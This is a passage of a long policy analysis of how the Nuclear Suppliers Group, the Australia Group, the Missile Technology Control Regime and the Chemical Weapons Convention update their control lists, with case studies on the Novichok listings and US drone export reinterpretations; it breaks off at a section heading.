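The Nuclear Suppliers Group was inactive between 1978 and 1991, although its guidelines stayed in place. In 1990 a committee of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference urged suppliers to coordinate controls on goods that Article III.2 of the treaty did not cover but that could help a nuclear weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, a party to the treaty. Iraq had bought dual-use goods that the guidelines did not cover and used them to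 build equipment on the trigger list.

Machine tools and furnaces are not especially designed for nuclear use, so they could not qualify for the trigger list, however often members updated it. In 1992 members therefore created a second list, for dual-use items, with a different test for inclusion. *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, published by VERTIC, a London organisation that works on treaty verification, puts the original dual-use list at about 65 items.

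At the same meeting in Warsaw, members adopted the requirement for safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities. They could change both the obligation and its technical trigger by the same consensus procedure because neither was in a treaty. In 2008, they also relaxed the rules without amending a treaty, allowing nuclear exports to India's safeguarded civilian facilities even though India did not accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities.

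### The review of 2010 to 2013

By 2010 members thought both lists needed a complete technical review. Their experts spent three years on it, and the plenary in Prague approved the results in June 2013. The Group counts 54 amendments. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Proposal to Amend the Nuclear Non-proliferation Import and Export Control Regulations* counts 53 and dates the start of the review to 2009. By either count, the lists changed more slowly than Wassenaar's, which are revised every year.

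The Canadian document shows the old and new wording side by side. The old entry for reactor pressure tubes, which hold fuel and coolant, covered only tubes for operating pressures above 50 atmospheres. The new entry had no pressure limit. A manufacturer could have argued under the old wording that a tube designed for 49 atmospheres was exempt, but the only test now was whether the tube was designed or prepared for a reactor. The old entry for zirconium fuel tubes required them to contain less than one part hafnium to 500 parts zirconium. The revised entry dropped that limit, and the Zangger list now gives the ratio in an explanatory note as typical of such tubes. Both revisions removed a number from the legal test and relied on the item's purpose.

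Governments can introduce errors when they copy the lists' numbers into national regulations. Canada's regulations covered certain large vacuum pumps able to reach a pressure below 10^4 torr, when the correct figure was 10^-4 torr. Normal atmospheric pressure is 760 torr, so that part of the test excluded no pumps. The error had a limited effect because a pump's size and speed also had to exceed other limits. Canada didn't need to consult the other members to fix it, because the international entry was correct.

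### A temperature limit for turboexpanders

Members recently corrected a number in the entry for turboexpanders, for example, which are machines that cool a gas by letting it expand through a turbine. A heavy-water plant can use them to liquefy hydrogen and then separate out the deuterium by distillation. The dual-use list had long covered turboexpanders designed for an outlet temperature of 35 kelvin (−238°C) or less and a flow of at least 1,000 kilograms of hydrogen an hour.

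At the 2025 plenary, members lowered the temperature range and added helium. The Group says the lower range reflects the temperatures at which the machines actually operate. Hydrogen boils at about 20 kelvin at normal pressure, so the old ceiling was higher than necessary. Lowering it should remove controls on some machines that do not get cold enough to matter, while adding helium extends the entry to machines that use that gas.

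Members made this revision to correct an imprecise limit, whereas Wassenaar raised its computer threshold to keep up with technical progress. The boiling point of hydrogen does not change, and many nuclear triggers have a similarly stable physical basis, which compute thresholds lack. For example, the Zangger list exempts heavy water for reactors up to 200 kilograms of deuterium per recipient country per year, and better technique is unlikely to let a reactor designed for many tonnes run on a small fraction of that.

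### How the Australia Group decides

The Australia Group began in 1985, after Iraq attacked Iran with chemical weapons made with ingredients bought from foreign companies. Its participants are 42 countries and the European Union, but not Russia or China. NTI's *Australia Group (AG)* describes common lists for chemical precursors (the ingredients of chemical weapons), chemical manufacturing equipment, dangerous organisms and toxins, and biological equipment.

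The Australia Group normally holds one plenary a year, usually in Paris, but its members also meet between plenaries to discuss how the controls are working. Proposals from these meetings can go through a silence procedure like the Nuclear Suppliers Group's, so a chemical can be added to the list within weeks of a meeting if no member objects.

### Adding the Novichok precursors

The Group used this route in 2020 for the precursors of Novichoks, a class of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed during the Cold War. Attackers had used a Novichok in Salisbury, England, on 4 March 2018 against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. In November 2019 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok agents to the treaty's schedules of controlled chemicals.

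Participants in the Australia Group discussed the precursors in Bratislava on 6 February 2020, and the chair announced their addition on 28 February (Australia Group, 2020). The chair's statement does not name the country that proposed the change. This last stage took 22 days and ended about three months after the treaty decision and almost two years after the attack. The chair described the listing as following and complementing the treaty decision, which suggests that participants had waited for it. They still finished before the treaty changes took effect on 7 June, a date given in ASNO's *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*, an account by Australia's safeguards office.

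The decision added 24 chemicals as entries 66 to 89, lengthening the precursor list by more than a third. Costanzi Research's *Australia Group update*, by the chemist Stefano Costanzi, divides them into two types. Seven contain phosphorus and are used to make Novichok agents such as A-232 and A-234. The other 17 are amidines, nitrogen compounds that form another part of many Novichok molecules. Phosphorus-containing precursors for some other Novichoks, including A-230, were already on the list because they are also used to make older nerve agents. A later presentation by Costanzi (2020) gives 22 additions, but the figure in the American rule that adopted the decision is also 24.

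That rule also covers mixtures. WorldECR's *BIS implements Australia Group changes* reports that a mixture needs a licence if one of the new precursors makes up at least 30% of its weight. If the rule covered only pure chemicals, an exporter could avoid it by diluting them, but a threshold set too low would catch many ordinary products. The same American rule added the coronavirus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome, along with a technical note on chambers for growing organisms.

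The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of the February 2020 Australia Group Intersessional Decisions* (2020) records that officials in Washington classed the precursors as "emerging technologies", although the chemistry was decades old. Vil Mirzayanov, who had worked in the Soviet programme, described the agents in a book published in 2009. After 2018, governments became more willing to discuss the agents openly and put their ingredients on a public list, so faster scientific review alone would probably not have brought the listing forward by much.

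Costanzi and Gregory Koblentz, a specialist in biological and chemical weapons, found gaps in the new controls. Costanzi points out in Costanzi Research's *CWC Schedule 1 amendment* that the treaty schedules still omitted a family of Novichoks that Mirzayanov had described. On 20 August 2020, less than six months after the Australia Group's announcement, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok that appears to have been outside the schedules. It seems to have contained a guanidine group, a nitrogen-rich structure that the broad new entries did not cover.

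The treaty's members also did not add any of the precursors to its schedules. The Australia Group's list requires participants to control exports of these chemicals, but it does not require factories to declare them to international inspectors and does not apply to Russia or China. Costanzi and Koblentz have called on the treaty's members to assess the key precursors as well.

Listing chemicals one at a time is another weakness. A chemist may be able to replace one branch of a molecule with a slightly longer one and obtain an unlisted precursor that works much the same. Costanzi and Koblentz therefore propose controlling families of precursors with a common structure. Such an entry would stay current for longer, but it might include thousands of chemicals that nobody has made, and customs officers could no longer identify a controlled substance by its registry number alone. Software that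 recognises chemical structures would make identification easier.

### Why the updates continued after 2022

Work on the nuclear lists continued after Russia invaded Ukraine, even though both countries belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Zangger Committee. *Export regulations revised to reflect nuclear group changes*, by the American trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, refers to changes that the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed on in June 2022, four months after the invasion. Members agreed on further changes in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

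In November 2025 the Zangger Committee revised its entries on heavy water. It added three production processes to the two already described, and a new entry for columns packed with the catalyst that such processes use. It removed infrared analysers because the ones in heavy-water plants are not especially designed for that purpose. It also clarified that deuterium and heavy water need controls only when they are for use in a reactor. The letter reporting these changes names Russia, Ukraine, China and the United States among the governments that made the decision.

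The most likely explanation is that these lists restrict other countries. Safeguards on trigger-list exports and the basic rule for dual-use goods are aimed at states without nuclear weapons. Russia already has nuclear weapons and gains little from helping another country build them. Its large nuclear industry also exports reactors, and common rules stop competitors from winning orders by asking for weaker safeguards. A Wassenaar entry on advanced chip-making equipment, by contrast, would restrict Russia itself.

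Russia does, however, have some stake in the nuclear lists. The EU copies the Group's dual-use entries into the list that its sanctions follow, which gives Russia a reason to resist additions that would affect its own purchases. Because the Group's debates are confidential, the record of steady small updates does not rule out the possibility that members have avoided proposing such additions or have dropped them before a plenary.

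The Australia Group has a simpler advantage because Russia is not a member and cannot object to changes. The group still needs agreement among governments as different as Hungary, India, Mexico and Turkey, but none of them is the main target of the others' sanctions. SIPRI found that the war affected all the regimes in 2025, but that they still made incremental updates to their lists. According to the University of Liège newsletter, Albania and Montenegro declared in October 2025 that they would adhere to the Australia Group's rules without joining, which leaves them without a vote on revisions.

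## The Missile Technology Control Regime's fixed threshold and its reinterpretation for drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers missiles, drones and other unmanned systems that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The G7 countries announced it in April 1987, and it now has 35 members, including Russia, Ukraine and India. China is not a member but agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines. Members change the control list, called the annex, by consensus. The central threshold, the ability to carry a 500-kilogram payload 300 kilometres, has not changed since 1987. The United States spent more than two years trying to persuade the other members to relax this threshold for slow drones. When that failed, it changed how it applied the threshold without changing the text.

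### The threshold and the presumption of denial

The thresholds of 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres describe a basic nuclear missile. According to Sputnik (2020), a Russian state news outlet, 500 kilograms is the minimum weight of a first-generation nuclear weapon and 300 kilometres is the minimum distance for a useful strategic strike. Sputnik is a weak authority on the subject, but the regime's own handbook supports the point about weight. According to the MTCR's *Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, nuclear weapons, unlike chemical and biological weapons, have a substantial minimum weight.

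Rockets and unmanned aircraft that meet both the range and payload thresholds belong to Category I, as do major subsystems such as rocket stages and guidance sets. Category II covers systems that can fly 300 kilometres with a lighter payload, along with many dual-use parts and materials. Governments have much more freedom to approve Category II exports.

For Category I, the MTCR guidelines set "a strong presumption to deny" exports, regardless of their purpose. A government may approve one only on "rare occasions". It must first obtain binding assurances from the buyer's government, and it takes responsibility for making sure the buyer uses the item as stated. It may not approve the export of factories that make Category I systems at all. However, the guidelines leave each decision to the exporting government's "sole and sovereign judgement" and are not legally binding.

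### Exchanging payload for fuel

A missile or drone can usually carry a heavier load if it flies a shorter distance. Officials therefore have to work out how far a system could fly with 500 kilograms on board, even if its manufacturer advertises a smaller payload.

For a propeller-driven drone, range is roughly:

R = K × ln(m₁/m₂)

Here m₁ is the mass at take-off, m₂ is the mass once the fuel is used up, and K is a distance that depends on the engine, the propeller and the shape of the aircraft. Suppose a drone has a maximum take-off mass of 2,000 kilograms. Its airframe weighs 1,200 kilograms, and the manufacturer sells it configured to carry 300 kilograms of cameras and 500 kilograms of fuel. If K is 10,000 kilometres, a plausible figure for a slow and efficient aircraft, the range is 10,000 × ln(2,000/1,500), or about 2,880 kilometres.

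This drone is in Category I if its airframe can hold 500 kilograms of payload, although the 300-kilogram payload in its brochure would put it in Category II. An owner could load the 500 kilograms by carrying 200 kilograms less fuel, and the range would then be 10,000 × ln(2,000/1,700), or about 1,630 kilometres. With that payload, the drone would need only about 52 kilograms of fuel to fly 300 kilometres.

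Some systems are too close to the threshold for a calculation to determine their category. The Nautilus Institute calculated that an American missile-defence interceptor would fly 261 kilometres with a 500-kilogram payload. Because the model had uncertainties and a simple upgrade to the motor was possible, the institute concluded that the interceptor might belong in Category I, which is subject to the strictest export rule for missiles.

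### Why a missile rule covered drones

The threshold applies to unmanned systems based on what they can do, "regardless of name/kind", according to NASA's *MTCR Scope*, a slide on export rules. A drone carrying a warhead on a one-way flight does the same job as a cruise missile. The guidelines exclude only manned aircraft, so a fighter is exempt even if it carries a heavier load much further.

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center cites a study that found over 600 types of drone in production, nearly 80% of which could fly more than 300 kilometres one way. The range limit therefore excluded few of them, and payload largely determined which ones fell into Category I. As drones grew larger, the category came to include surveillance aircraft such as the American Reaper and Global Hawk.

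*Drones aren't missiles, so don't regulate them like they are* (2017), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that the rule had not kept up with technology. Ford (2020), then a US assistant secretary of state, made the same case on the government's behalf in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*. He wrote that many modern drones met the 1987 definition without posing the nuclear threat the regime was meant to address.

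Raising the payload limit enough to release the Reaper would also have released missiles able to carry a first-generation nuclear weapon. Members needed another property to distinguish drones from missiles, and the United States proposed speed.

The United States presented a white paper at the 2017 plenary and a formal proposal in March 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). Under the proposal, members would treat drones with a maximum speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, unless they were cruise missiles, which the proposal defined. After discussions with other members, the United States lowered the limit to 700 kilometres an hour to leave a wider gap below the speeds of known cruise missiles. It also excluded drones specially designed for stealth from the proposed change.

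By Ford's count, members discussed the idea at five meetings of technical experts, two meetings of a separate policy forum and two plenaries. They had still not reached consensus after the October 2019 plenary in Auckland. Ford blamed "foot-dragging" by some members and hinted at Russia. *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, 2022) attributes the failure mainly to Russian opposition.

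The regime then cancelled all its meetings in 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service (2021), the US government told Congress it had acted alone because there were "no venues for further progress". The cancellations can explain only when the US acted, since the proposal had already been stuck for two years.

### The July 2020 reinterpretation

President Trump announced on 24 July 2020 that the United States would treat drones with a maximum airspeed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II for licensing, even if they met the 500-kilogram and 300-kilometre test. The United States returned to its original speed limit because the new policy already excluded cruise missiles, so Ford considered the extra gap unnecessary. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* lists the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk among the drones affected. Cruise missiles, hypersonic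 aircraft and the most advanced combat drones stayed under the presumption of denial, and the United States continued to refuse exports of production facilities.

The change was a matter of policy for military drones, which the State Department licenses, but the Commerce Department also issued a regulation for dual-use drones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Change to the License Review Policy for Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS)* (2021), a final rule that took effect on 12 January 2021 without public comment, added a note to the licensing rules. Under the note, officials review applications for these drones case by case instead of starting from a policy of denial. Exporters still needed a licence, and the drones remained in Category I of the international annex.

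Ford based the policy on two phrases in the guidelines. He argued that evidence can overcome a "presumption", as it can the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial, and that members had been wrong to treat it as a ban. The guidelines also leave the decision to each government's sovereign judgement. On this reading, the United States had only explained in advance when it would consider the presumption overcome.

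This argument explains the word "presumption" better than it explains the rest of the paragraph. A court overcomes the presumption of innocence with evidence about one defendant, whereas the 2020 policy set the presumption aside for a whole class of aircraft before anyone had applied to buy one. The policy is also hard to reconcile with the limit of "rare occasions". Ford answered that officials would still assess every sale, including the buyer's record on proliferation, and that no buyer could count on approval. This keeps individual review but drops the expectation that most applications will fail.

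The change seems to have had modest effects on sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected only about 20 more licence applications a year, partly because few American commercial drones were large enough to be affected. President Biden kept the policy, but in September 2025 the Congressional Research Service named only France, Italy, Germany and the United Kingdom as recipients of American Category I drones, all of them MTCR members. The list may be incomplete, but Reuters (2025) reported that the United Arab Emirates and countries in Eastern Europe had struggled to buy the best American drones.

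### The September 2025 reinterpretation

The State Department announced a second reinterpretation on 15 September 2025. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had approved it as a policy update under an April 2025 executive order on defence sales, according to ExecutiveGov's *State Department Updates Drone Export Policy*. The department would now review requests for large drones much as it does those for crewed fighter aircraft, case by case under its general policy on arms sales. Kuramitsu (2025) reports in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* that the department had told congressional committees on 3 September that missile controls had to keep up with technology.

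The comparison with fighters draws on the guidelines' exclusion of "manned aircraft". It makes some practical sense, since a government willing to sell a country F-16s may see little reason to refuse it a slower drone. But it is a weaker reading of the text than Ford's, because the exclusion does not cover an aircraft without a pilot. The policy therefore seems to rest on the sovereign judgement clause alone.

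The scope was also less clear than in 2020, when there was a speed limit. The Washington Institute (2025) noted just after the announcement that the government had not explained which drones it would export, or to whom. Reuters described the policy as covering Reaper-style and other advanced military drones. It reported that the policy opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers, which the country had requested that spring but not yet bought. Kuramitsu's account a month later does not report a completed sale.

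### Changes in 2026

In 2026 the United States relaxed its rules for smaller drones but kept the old threshold for large ones. An interim final rule of 20 January, described in Arnold & Porter's *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements For Certain Civil UAV Exports* (2026), lets companies export certain civil drones with a range of 300 kilometres or more to a group of mostly allied countries without an individual licence. Drones that can carry 500 kilograms that far do not qualify.

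A final rule of 13 August raised the flight time at which national security controls on civil drones begin, from 30 minutes to three hours. It also made some military drones eligible for the same licence exception, again only below the 500-kilogram and 300-kilometre threshold, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls*. American exporters of the largest drones must therefore still calculate payload and range, even though exceeding the threshold no longer leads to a presumption of denial.

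China changed its own drone controls two months later, announcing new rules on 19 October that took effect on 18 November. The rules also use a flight time of three hours. Chen's *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (2026) reports that they tighten controls on some higher-risk items and simplify exports of products now in wide civilian use. Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026) also reports that the Commerce Ministry cited China's non-proliferation obligations. Like the United States, China could revise its national thresholds without asking the MTCR's members.

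### Whether reinterpretation saved the rule or weakened it

Ford argued for reinterpretation mainly because he thought an obsolete rule harms the regime. In his account, when members refuse to sell drones that pose little nuclear risk, less careful suppliers sell them instead, and the members lose both the business and their influence over how buyers use the aircraft. He warned that institutions that cannot adapt "risk shattering". The Mitchell Institute (2021), which favours looser export controls, similarly argued that the rule was pushing American partners towards Chinese drones.

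Opponents worry that loosening the controls on drones would set a precedent for missiles. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official who worked on the regime for many years, warned in 2018 about changing the drone controls, even by agreement among members. He pointed out that armies increasingly use ballistic and cruise missiles with conventional warheads, so the same reasoning could justify relaxing the rules for those too. Reinterpretation adds a further problem because it doesn't require other members' agreement. Russia has the same right to sovereign judgement as the United States and could use it to export missiles.

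The behaviour of non-members supports part of Ford's case. The Congressional Research Service cites press and expert reports that China and the United Arab Emirates have exported Category I drones, although an Emirati official denied in 2018 that his country made or exported any. China's sales were among the reasons for the American reinterpretation, so they cannot be a response to it. But Israel, which is also not a member, follows the regime's guidelines, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

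An American official told Reuters that the 2025 policy would stop the United States from ceding the drone market to Turkey and China. Turkey complicates this argument because it is also a member of the MTCR and has competed under the same guidelines, perhaps partly with drones too small for Category I. The first reinterpretation also did not satisfy Washington, since the government made a second and apparently broader one five years later.

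There is little public sign that other members have copied the United States. Brockmann and colleagues describe the international response to the 2020 policy as muted, although members of Congress and American arms control experts criticised the policy. The regime has also kept working, and SIPRI includes it among the regimes that managed small list updates in 2025. This evidence is only partly reassuring, because export decisions are often confidential and a government could relax its practice without announcing a new interpretation.

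The United States itself provides the clearest evidence for Van Diepen's concern. In 2021 it agreed to supply Australia with Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can carry a 500-kilogram payload more than 1,000 kilometres. It also lifted its last limits on South Korea's missiles, which a 2001 bilateral agreement had restricted to a range of 300 kilometres and a payload of 500 kilograms. Brockmann and colleagues found no member that had publicly questioned whether either decision complied with the guidelines. China, which is not a member, criticised the agreement with Australia.

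Neither decision shows that the drone policy caused a wider loosening. Washington had already agreed in 2012 to let South Korea build missiles with a range of 800 kilometres, and a sale to a close ally could qualify as one of the "rare occasions" on which the guidelines allow such exports. But some American analysts now want to go further than the 2025 change, which CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* calls modest. The paper argues that selective exports of faster and more lethal American missiles, as well as drones, would improve security. This is close to what Van Diepen predicted, that the loosening would extend from drones to missiles.

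The US reinterpretation also leaves the rule unchanged for other members. The annex still places the Reaper in the same category as a ballistic missile, and a member that follows the customary reading must refuse most sales of comparable drones. The United States had been the main advocate of a common speed limit, but now has less reason to make concessions to get one. It can correct its own policy more easily than an international text, but another administration could withdraw or widen that policy just as easily, without the consent of the other 34 members.

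## The Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for changing its schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 member states, including Russia, China and the United States. Unlike the export control regimes, it is a binding treaty, but its members can change its lists of chemicals without ratifying anything. A change binds all members, including any that voted against it, and none can opt out of an individual entry.

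The treaty has its own organisation in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its members meet once a year as the Conference of the States Parties. An Executive Council of 41 states runs its business between sessions, and a Director-General heads the OPCW's staff, the Technical Secretariat.

### What the three schedules do

The treaty's Annex on Chemicals contains three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents such as sarin, blister agents such as mustard gas, and some ingredients used in the last step of making them. These chemicals have few or no uses except as weapons. A state may hold them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and no more than a tonne in total. It must declare the facilities that make them, admit inspectors, and normally tell the OPCW 30 days before sending any to another member. It does not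 have to declare laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, as Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) note in *Updating the CWC*.

Schedule 2 covers chemicals that could serve as weapons or as ingredients for them but also have peaceful uses, usually in smaller quantities. A state must declare a plant that handles more than 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical. Thiodiglycol, the ink ingredient with a one-tonne limit, is in this schedule. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, an ingredient of plastics that armies used as a poison gas in the First World War. Declarations for these start at 30 tonnes a year.

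Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical, whether or not it is in the schedules, is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. This rule is known as the general-purpose criterion. The annex, as reproduced in the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The Novichok that poisoned Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018 was therefore already a prohibited weapon, although it was in no schedule.

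An unlisted agent is not subject to routine declarations, inspections or transfer notices, but using it as a weapon is still illegal. An outdated schedule therefore does less damage than an outdated threshold in an outright ban, such as MIRI's draft limit on training runs.

### Article XV step by step

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out one procedure for amending the treaty and a simpler one for changing its annexes. To amend the treaty's main text, a third of the members (65 of 193) must support considering the proposal within 30 days of its circulation. A special conference must then adopt it with a majority of all members in favour and none against. The amendment takes effect 30 days after every state that voted for it has ratified it. A single vote against an amendment can therefore block it, as can one supporting state's failure to ratify it.

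The simplified procedure in paragraphs 4 and 5 applies to every change to the Annex on Chemicals. It also applies to purely administrative or technical changes to the annexes on verification and confidentiality. The drafters excluded the rules on challenge inspections, which one member can demand on another's territory at short notice, and the definitions that relate only to such inspections. They also excluded two sections of the Confidentiality Annex. Changing any of these requires a full amendment.

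The simplified procedure has six steps:

1. A member state sends its proposal to the Director-General, who promptly passes it on to all members and the Executive Council.
2. The Director-General has 60 days from receiving the proposal to evaluate its possible consequences for the treaty and report on them.
3. The Executive Council has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend that members adopt or reject it. The Council also considers whether the simplified procedure covers the change. Members must acknowledge the recommendation within 10 days.
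4. Members have 90 days from receiving the recommendation to object. If none does, the recommendation stands, whether it was for adoption or rejection.
5. If any member objects, the Conference decides at its next session.
6. The Director-General notifies members of an approved change, which takes effect for all of them 180 days later unless the Council or the Conference has chosen a different period.

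Step 4 is a form of tacit approval, but an objection has less force than in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where it stops the change. In the OPCW, an objection sends the decision to the Conference, which aims for consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. The right to object also helps a state whose proposal the Council has rejected, because a single objection to the rejection sends the proposal to the Conference.

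An uncontested proposal should take no more than about 360 days: 90 for the Council, 90 for objections and 180 before the change takes effect. A contested one also has to wait for the Conference, which normally meets only once a year.

### Saxitoxin and the first change

Members first used the simplified procedure to solve a food safety problem. Saxitoxin, a Schedule 1 chemical, is a poison that plankton produce and shellfish accumulate, sometimes in amounts that kill people who eat them. More than 30 countries were testing shellfish for this kind of poisoning in the late 1990s, and laboratories needed tiny samples of pure saxitoxin to calibrate the tests.

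Nobody could predict when toxic plankton would appear, so laboratories sometimes needed new samples urgently. The OPCW's *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998) records that deliveries that once took days could take six to eight weeks because of the treaty's notification rules. Most countries could no longer obtain a radioactive form of saxitoxin used in research, and some work on antidotes had stopped. Thirteen scientists signed a statement that the 30-day notice period put lives at risk and that transfers of less than 5 milligrams would meet the urgent needs; one supplier shipped samples in units of 0.36 milligrams.

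Canada requested a change, and the Executive Council recommended adding a paragraph to the Verification Annex, which contains the treaty's rules on declarations and inspections. The new paragraph let states transferring up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic purposes notify the OPCW by the time of the transfer instead of 30 days ahead. No state objected, and the new rule took effect on 31 October 1999. Saxitoxin stayed in Schedule 1, and all other transfers of it still required 30 days' notice.

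The change was uncontested but not especially quick. The Council made its recommendation after lengthy negotiations, according to a German government memorandum in the Bundesrat's *Verordnung zu einer verwaltungsmäßigen Modifikation des Chemiewaffenübereinkommens* (2003). The rule took effect 13 months after the scientists' warning and two and a half years after the treaty entered into force. Finland was the first state to report a matching change in its own law, set to take effect on the same day, according to the OPCW's *Amendments to National Implementing Legislation* (2000).

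### A second change, for Libya

Another change to the Verification Annex went through much faster. The treaty had given states until April 2003 to convert former chemical weapons factories to peaceful uses, but Libya joined in 2004 and wanted to convert its plant at Rabta. Javits, the American ambassador to the OPCW, reported in an unclassified cable published as part of *Cablegate* that the Executive Council had unanimously recommended a solution at its session of 12–15 October 2004. OPCW (2005) describes the result as a technical change that makes it possible for states that join late to convert such factories.

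The change took effect on 31 January 2005, about three and a half months after the Council session, according to the United Nations' *Addenda to Statements of Treaties and International Agreements*. That is too short for a 90-day objection period followed by the usual 180 days, so members must have used the option of a shorter wait.

The Libyan case also required a broad reading of "technical". Members were reopening an expired deadline in the rules on weapons factories, a larger change than shortening the notice for transfers of a few milligrams of shellfish poison. Under Article XV, the Council decides what counts as technical, or the Conference does if there is an objection. No objection stopped the Libyan change.

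These two precedents show that Costanzi and Koblentz are wrong to call the 2019 Novichok decision the first modification of the treaty. Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* quotes a narrower claim by Director-General Fernando Arias, that members were updating the Annex on Chemicals for the first time. Arias is correct, because both earlier changes were to the Verification Annex and the schedules had not changed since the treaty entered into force in 1997.

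### From the Salisbury attack to a formal proposal

Western governments knew about the Novichok programme by the 1990s. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, these governments kept the agents out of the treaty negotiations to protect their intelligence sources and to avoid publicising a new class of weapon. In 2011 the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board considered the reports about Novichoks but had no information to confirm them.

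After the Salisbury attack, several members called for a change to the schedules before any formally proposed one. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, a history by the former OPCW official Kelle, traces the first mention to Guatemala, which asked on 4 April 2018 whether the attack might lead to the use of Article XV. Two weeks later Russia, which Britain had accused of the attack, recommended that the Director-General draft changes. But only a member state can start the procedure, and Kelle writes that those calling for a change did not fully appreciate this. The Scientific Advisory Board reviewed the published evidence that summer and recommended considering whether to change the schedules.

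According to Kelle, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a joint proposal on 16 October 2018, more than seven months after the attack. Costanzi and Koblentz give the date as 25 October, but Kelle's date fits the treaty's timetable better because the Council made its recommendation exactly 90 days after 16 October.

| Date | Step | Days since the joint proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two Novichok families | 0 |
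| 30 November 2018 | Russia submits its own proposal, with five groups of chemicals | 45 |
| 14 December 2018 | The Director-General evaluates the joint proposal | 59 |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends the joint proposal | 90 |
| 29 January 2019 | The Director-General evaluates the Russian proposal | 105 |
| 25 February 2019 | The Executive Council rejects the Russian proposal | 132 |
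| 9 April 2019 | Russia and Burundi object to the Council's recommendations | 175 |
| 27 November 2019 | The Conference adopts both proposals, without Russia's fifth group | 407 |
| 10 December 2019 | The Director-General notifies members | 420 |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes take effect | 600 |

### What Russia and the sponsors traded

The Council recommended the joint proposal in January 2019. Russia dissociated itself from the consensus but did not block it. In February the Council rejected Russia's own proposal. Russia had submitted its five groups as a package, and the Secretariat had found that one of them did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1.

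Russia objected to the joint proposal on 9 April, five days before it would have passed by default. Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian package, so both proposals went to the Conference. Without an objection, the joint proposal could have taken effect around 11 October 2019, so the objection delayed the Novichok listing by about eight months.

Russia suggested merging the two proposals. The sponsors of the joint proposal refused and wanted the Conference to decide on each separately. In September Russia dropped its fifth group, and on 27 November the Conference approved two separate decisions together by consensus.

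The first two of Russia's five groups were much narrower versions of the families in the joint proposal, so they added little. The third was a single Novichok compound from a different family. The fourth consisted of two families of carbamates, which attack the nervous system in a similar way to Novichoks but are chemically unrelated to them. The United States had studied these carbamates as possible weapons during the Cold War but never weaponised them. Listing them may have appealed to Russia partly because of this American research, since the rest of the debate was about a Soviet programme.

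Members left out the fifth group, 14 compounds called formaldoximes. Some Western publications had described them as Novichoks, but without verifiable evidence. According to Kelle, specialists thought they were unlikely to have been the Salisbury agent, because they were expected to break down readily in water and the agent had persisted in the environment.

The sponsors did not necessarily need this bargain, because two-thirds of the Conference could have adopted their proposal over Russia's objection. But a vote would probably have led to a wider dispute when members were already divided over chemical attacks in Syria. By accepting two extra entries, the sponsors got a list that Russia had publicly supported.

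### Listing families of chemicals

The two proposals show the difference between listing a family of chemicals and listing compounds one by one. Entries 13 and 14 of Schedule 1, which come mainly from the joint proposal, each describe a fixed molecular core with four positions where the attached chains can vary. Each chain can have up to ten carbon atoms, which allows 879 possible chains without rings.

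Two of the positions can hold any of these chains or just a hydrogen atom, so each has 880 possibilities. The other two positions are on the same nitrogen atom, so swapping their chains makes no difference, and they have 879 × 880 / 2 = 386,760 possible combinations. The number of possible compounds is therefore:

880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 3 × 10^11

Counting rings and salts removes even this limit. Russia's versions of the same two families allowed chains of only one or two carbon atoms and covered seven compounds in all.

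The broad entries avoid the weakness of the Australia Group's compound-by-compound list. However, Russia objected that some chemicals in these families might not be very toxic, and cited the long-chain examples in the joint proposal. These examples had not previously appeared in the open literature on Novichoks. The sponsors may have chosen them deliberately, since a family entry lets governments control an agent without publishing its exact structure.

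The broad entries seem to have had little effect on industry. The Scientific Advisory Board found no commercial sources or current uses for any of the families it reviewed, so a definition covering billions of compounds may affect hardly any factories. In August 2019, the United States asked American companies how the proposed additions would affect them. The request also revealed the contents of Russia's proposal, which the OPCW had not made public.

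Entry 15, from Russia's third group, covers only one compound, so its close relatives remain outside Schedule 1. Entry 16 covers the carbamate families.

Some of the newly listed compounds had already been in Schedule 2, under an older family entry for chemicals with a certain phosphorus-carbon bond, and the 2019 decisions placed them under stricter rules. The Salisbury agent had not previously been in any schedule.

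### What changed for member states in June 2020
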